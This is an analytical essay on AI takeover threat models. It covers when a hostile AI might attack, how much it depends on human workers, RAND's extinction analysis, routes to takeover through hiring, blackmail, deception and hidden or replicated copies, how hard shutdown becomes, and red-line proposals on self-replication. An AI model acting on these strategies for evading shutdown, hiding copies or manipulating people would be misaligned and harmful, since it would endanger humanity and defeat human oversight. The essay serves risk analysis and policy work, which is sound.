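
Good monitoring can therefore push a hostile system to attack early. People are still better off with it. With h at 10% and self-sufficiency ten years away, the system waits and has a 21% chance of success overall. With h at 50% it attacks at once, and its chance is 5%. (A failed attack could still kill a great many people.)

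In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky also expects hostile AI systems to wait. He compares them to people planning a revolt, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win. He expects scattered incidents in the meantime but doubts they would make the world stop using AI. If he is right, years of good behaviour by dependent systems would be weak evidence of how they would behave later.

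### Would people stay useful?

Some people have argued that AI systems would still need humans after taking over. Humans maintain and replace themselves, so an AI could treat them as a useful part of the natural environment, much as people have used forests and animals.

The usual reply is that this requires an odd combination of abilities. The AI systems would have to be efficient enough to subjugate humanity, yet unable to get more work from the same energy by building robots than by feeding people.

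A robot could use more energy than a person but need far less land to supply it. A person runs on about 100 watts of food energy, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, while a robot that draws 500 watts for 20 hours a day uses 10 kilowatt-hours. Crops capture very little of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding one person takes around 600 square metres of wheat at average yields. Five solar panels, covering about ten square metres, could power the robot, which would also work more than twice as many hours as a person.

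So the reply is probably right about an economy that can already make good robots cheaply. Until then, people have the advantage, because they already exist and can do jobs that robots can't. In one imagined case, a system plans to move to Jupiter and use the planet's matter. It needs people until it has established itself there, and doesn't care what happens to them afterwards.

Something similar happened to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work.

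### What extinction would take

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also considered whether the AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable by producing a few hundred megatons of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

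The team identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer says that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail if it lacked any one of the required capabilities. The last of these is the ability to keep operating without people, which the AI would need because killing the final survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report says that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

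This is convincing for pathogens but less so for the gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists the minimum requirements for the gas scenario as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, but not the ability to run without human maintainers. A system that didn't care about surviving could have the gases made while people still ran the factories. It would have to hide an enormous amount of production, though, and the RAND team admitted that it was unclear how AI would help to bring this about.

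Even if it used pathogens, an AI would need to keep running only until the last survivors died. A solar-powered site with spare chips and a large stock of robots might run for several years without being able to make more of either. Extinction could therefore happen well before AI systems became self-sufficient, and the systems responsible would stop running some time later.

### Taking over without killing everyone

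In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that the RAND team set the bar too high, because those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, not counting people who died in the fighting before the bombing.

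The Existential Risk Observatory adds that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. The fourth RAND capability might then matter only at the end, because the AI could use human workers to build the machines that would replace them.

The occupation of the Netherlands also shows that being needed doesn't always keep people safe, because a power can depend on a population's work without needing every person in it. The occupiers needed Dutch farmers, railway staff and factory workers, and they still murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews.

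An AI system might need only a small share of humanity. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation could perhaps manage with thousands of human workers, while Lee's guesses start in the millions. Ten million workers would be about 0.1% of the world's population. These workers would need farmers, doctors and children to succeed them, so the system would have to keep more people than it employed, but it still wouldn't need all eight billion.

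An AI system in power could get people to do the work in several ways. It could hire them with money from hacked banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, as the Observatory suggests. Karnofsky adds blackmail, deception and sincere promises, such as that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its helpers better when it does. Most of those people would also have an ordinary reason to keep working, since the power stations that supply the AI also supply their homes.

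Dependence would still give people some bargaining power. If power-station workers stopped work together, much of the grid could fail within about a day. A strike like this could work even against a system that placed no value on human life, as long as the system was trying to keep running. But it would also cut power to the workers' own water supply and hospitals, and a system that could read their messages might stop the strike before it began. The system could also move its most important copies to sites with their own solar panels.

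### Enough copies to win

Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together, though many people expect that this would take a superintelligence. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain us.

His numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough for

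10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. A developer could spend this on running about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

This is far more than the 200,000 or so copies of GPT-5 that Yudkowsky and Soares guessed were running in August 2025. Karnofsky was describing a system that might arrive around 2036, and his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But 30 million skilled workers working around the clock would still be formidable.

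This requires the systems to coordinate but not to self-replicate, because the developer starts the copies to make money. Karnofsky assumes that the systems cooperate against us and leaves the question of why they would to other essays. If systems from different companies had different goals, some of them might help people stop the others. He thinks this balance of power would fail if AI systems generally had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate to achieve them. His conclusion depends much more on these two conditions than on the exact number of copies.

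Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for AI systems, and says the systems would need a "headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies might rent it for them, so that it looked like any other business. The systems might instead take over a company's data centre while appearing to do their normal work. A headquarters could grow until it had enough weapons or allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

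Such a headquarters would still need chips and electricity from outside. It wouldn't have to make them if it could buy them, just as some countries buy most of their weapons and computers.

### Which outcomes need replication?

| Outcome | Software replication | Physical replication |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, after which AI lasts indefinitely | Something in the AI population must be able to do it | The AI population as a whole must be able to do it |
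| Extinction, after which AI eventually stops | Not needed, though hidden copies would help | Not needed |
| Takeover with people alive | Not needed if developers have already started enough copies | Not needed while people make the hardware |
| Lesser catastrophe | Not needed | Not needed |

One system with the right access could cause a lesser catastrophe, such as a long blackout across a continent or a pandemic that killed millions, from a single data centre. Dependence on people is a weak restraint here, because most of the people who maintain the system would survive. It might deter a system from starting a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, but it would give less protection to a region that supplied nothing the system needed.

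Software replication matters most for a takeover if people have kept the number of AI systems small. Karnofsky considers a world in which human-level AI uses only a tiny share of the available computing, leaving what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and earn money to rent more machines. Outsiders might mistake it for a small group of traders. Limiting the number of systems therefore protects people only if no system can get around the limit.

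Today's systems don't seem able to do any of this on a large scale. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that these systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The abilities that Axios says would have to improve, including long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown, don't require a system to keep running without people.

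### Switching a system off

A system confined to one company's data centres depends on a few people who know where it is and can cut its power. If it copies itself onto machines around the world, it then depends on everyone who keeps the power grids and networks running. They can't shut these down without also cutting off hospitals and water supplies, so nobody is in a position to turn the system off, even though it is no more self-sufficient than before.

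To remove a system that has spread, people must find every copy that is running or could be restarted, because a single missed copy that can replicate could spread again. Suppose there are 20 hidden copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the investigators would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each.

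Confinement also gives people time to correct mistakes. If a company discovers that its model has a dangerous goal, it can stop the model, retrain it and start the new version, but retraining doesn't change copies that the company can't reach.

A system kept at known sites can still be dangerous if its operators don't notice a problem, or if they depend on it too much to dare turn it off. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified, along with deception and self-preservation. It warns that governments have no common framework for judging which abilities could lead to a loss of control. They rely mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently during tests.

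### Red lines on self-replication

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023. Their first statement called for red lines that, if crossed, would require people to terminate the system, "including all copies", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Terminating every copy would be much harder if the system had already hidden some of them.

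IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists set out in Beijing in March 2024, holds that no system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

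The rule limits what systems are able to do, as well as what they do. If "able" refers to skill, the rule would prohibit almost any superintelligence. It is more practical if "able" includes opportunity, because developers could then comply by keeping a skilled system away from its own weights and from computers that could run them.

Several of the systems that Pan and colleagues tested seem to have crossed this line on a literal reading, because the researchers approved the copying but gave no help beyond access and instructions. The line probably doesn't cover the tests in which GLM-5.2 and Palisade's Claude agents installed other, weaker models. The Beijing statement also prohibits autonomous cyberattacks, but only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

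The replication rule doesn't distinguish between saving a copy of the weights and running it, and it doesn't mention acquiring hardware. A separate rule against actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence might cover buying or stealing computers, but "unduly" can be read in many ways.

Later proposals are less strict. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, so a system would need permission to copy itself but not human help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has a similar example. It also suggests prohibiting systems that people couldn't immediately terminate after losing control of them. This prohibition addresses the danger more directly, because it would apply to any system that was hard to shut down, even if it had never copied itself.

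The campaign wants governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't endorse any specific ones. Its plan for that date is a United Nations resolution or ministerial statement that would start negotiations, so a binding treaty would come later. The International Dialogues have meanwhile turned to nearer-term threats. Their London Declaration focuses on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control among the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

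### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI now gives replication lower priority than it once did. Its earlier framework treated "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, as Pan and colleagues point out. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the research categories could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, and that OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for them.

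The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company is doomed to fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially for autonomous replication. His objection is stronger for a superintelligence, which might find methods nobody has listed. But a company can't test for a danger it can't describe at all.

OpenAI's tracked categories still cover part of the process. A system that broke into computers to install its copies would need cybersecurity skills. If those skills reach the critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until adequate safeguards exist. A system that rented its computers legally wouldn't need those skills. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra had approached the critical level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*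 (Constantin, 2026).

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks that Pan and colleagues described in early 2025 covered keeping copies running as well as making them. Their threat models included an AI surviving autonomously and maintaining a network of agents. Companies revise these documents often, so the description may no longer hold.

The Beijing rule on replication would also do little to stop AI systems from becoming self-sufficient with human permission. If companies automate mines, power stations and chip factories because it is profitable, people will have approved every step. People could then lose the power to stop the systems by refusing to work, even if the systems never copy themselves without authorisation.
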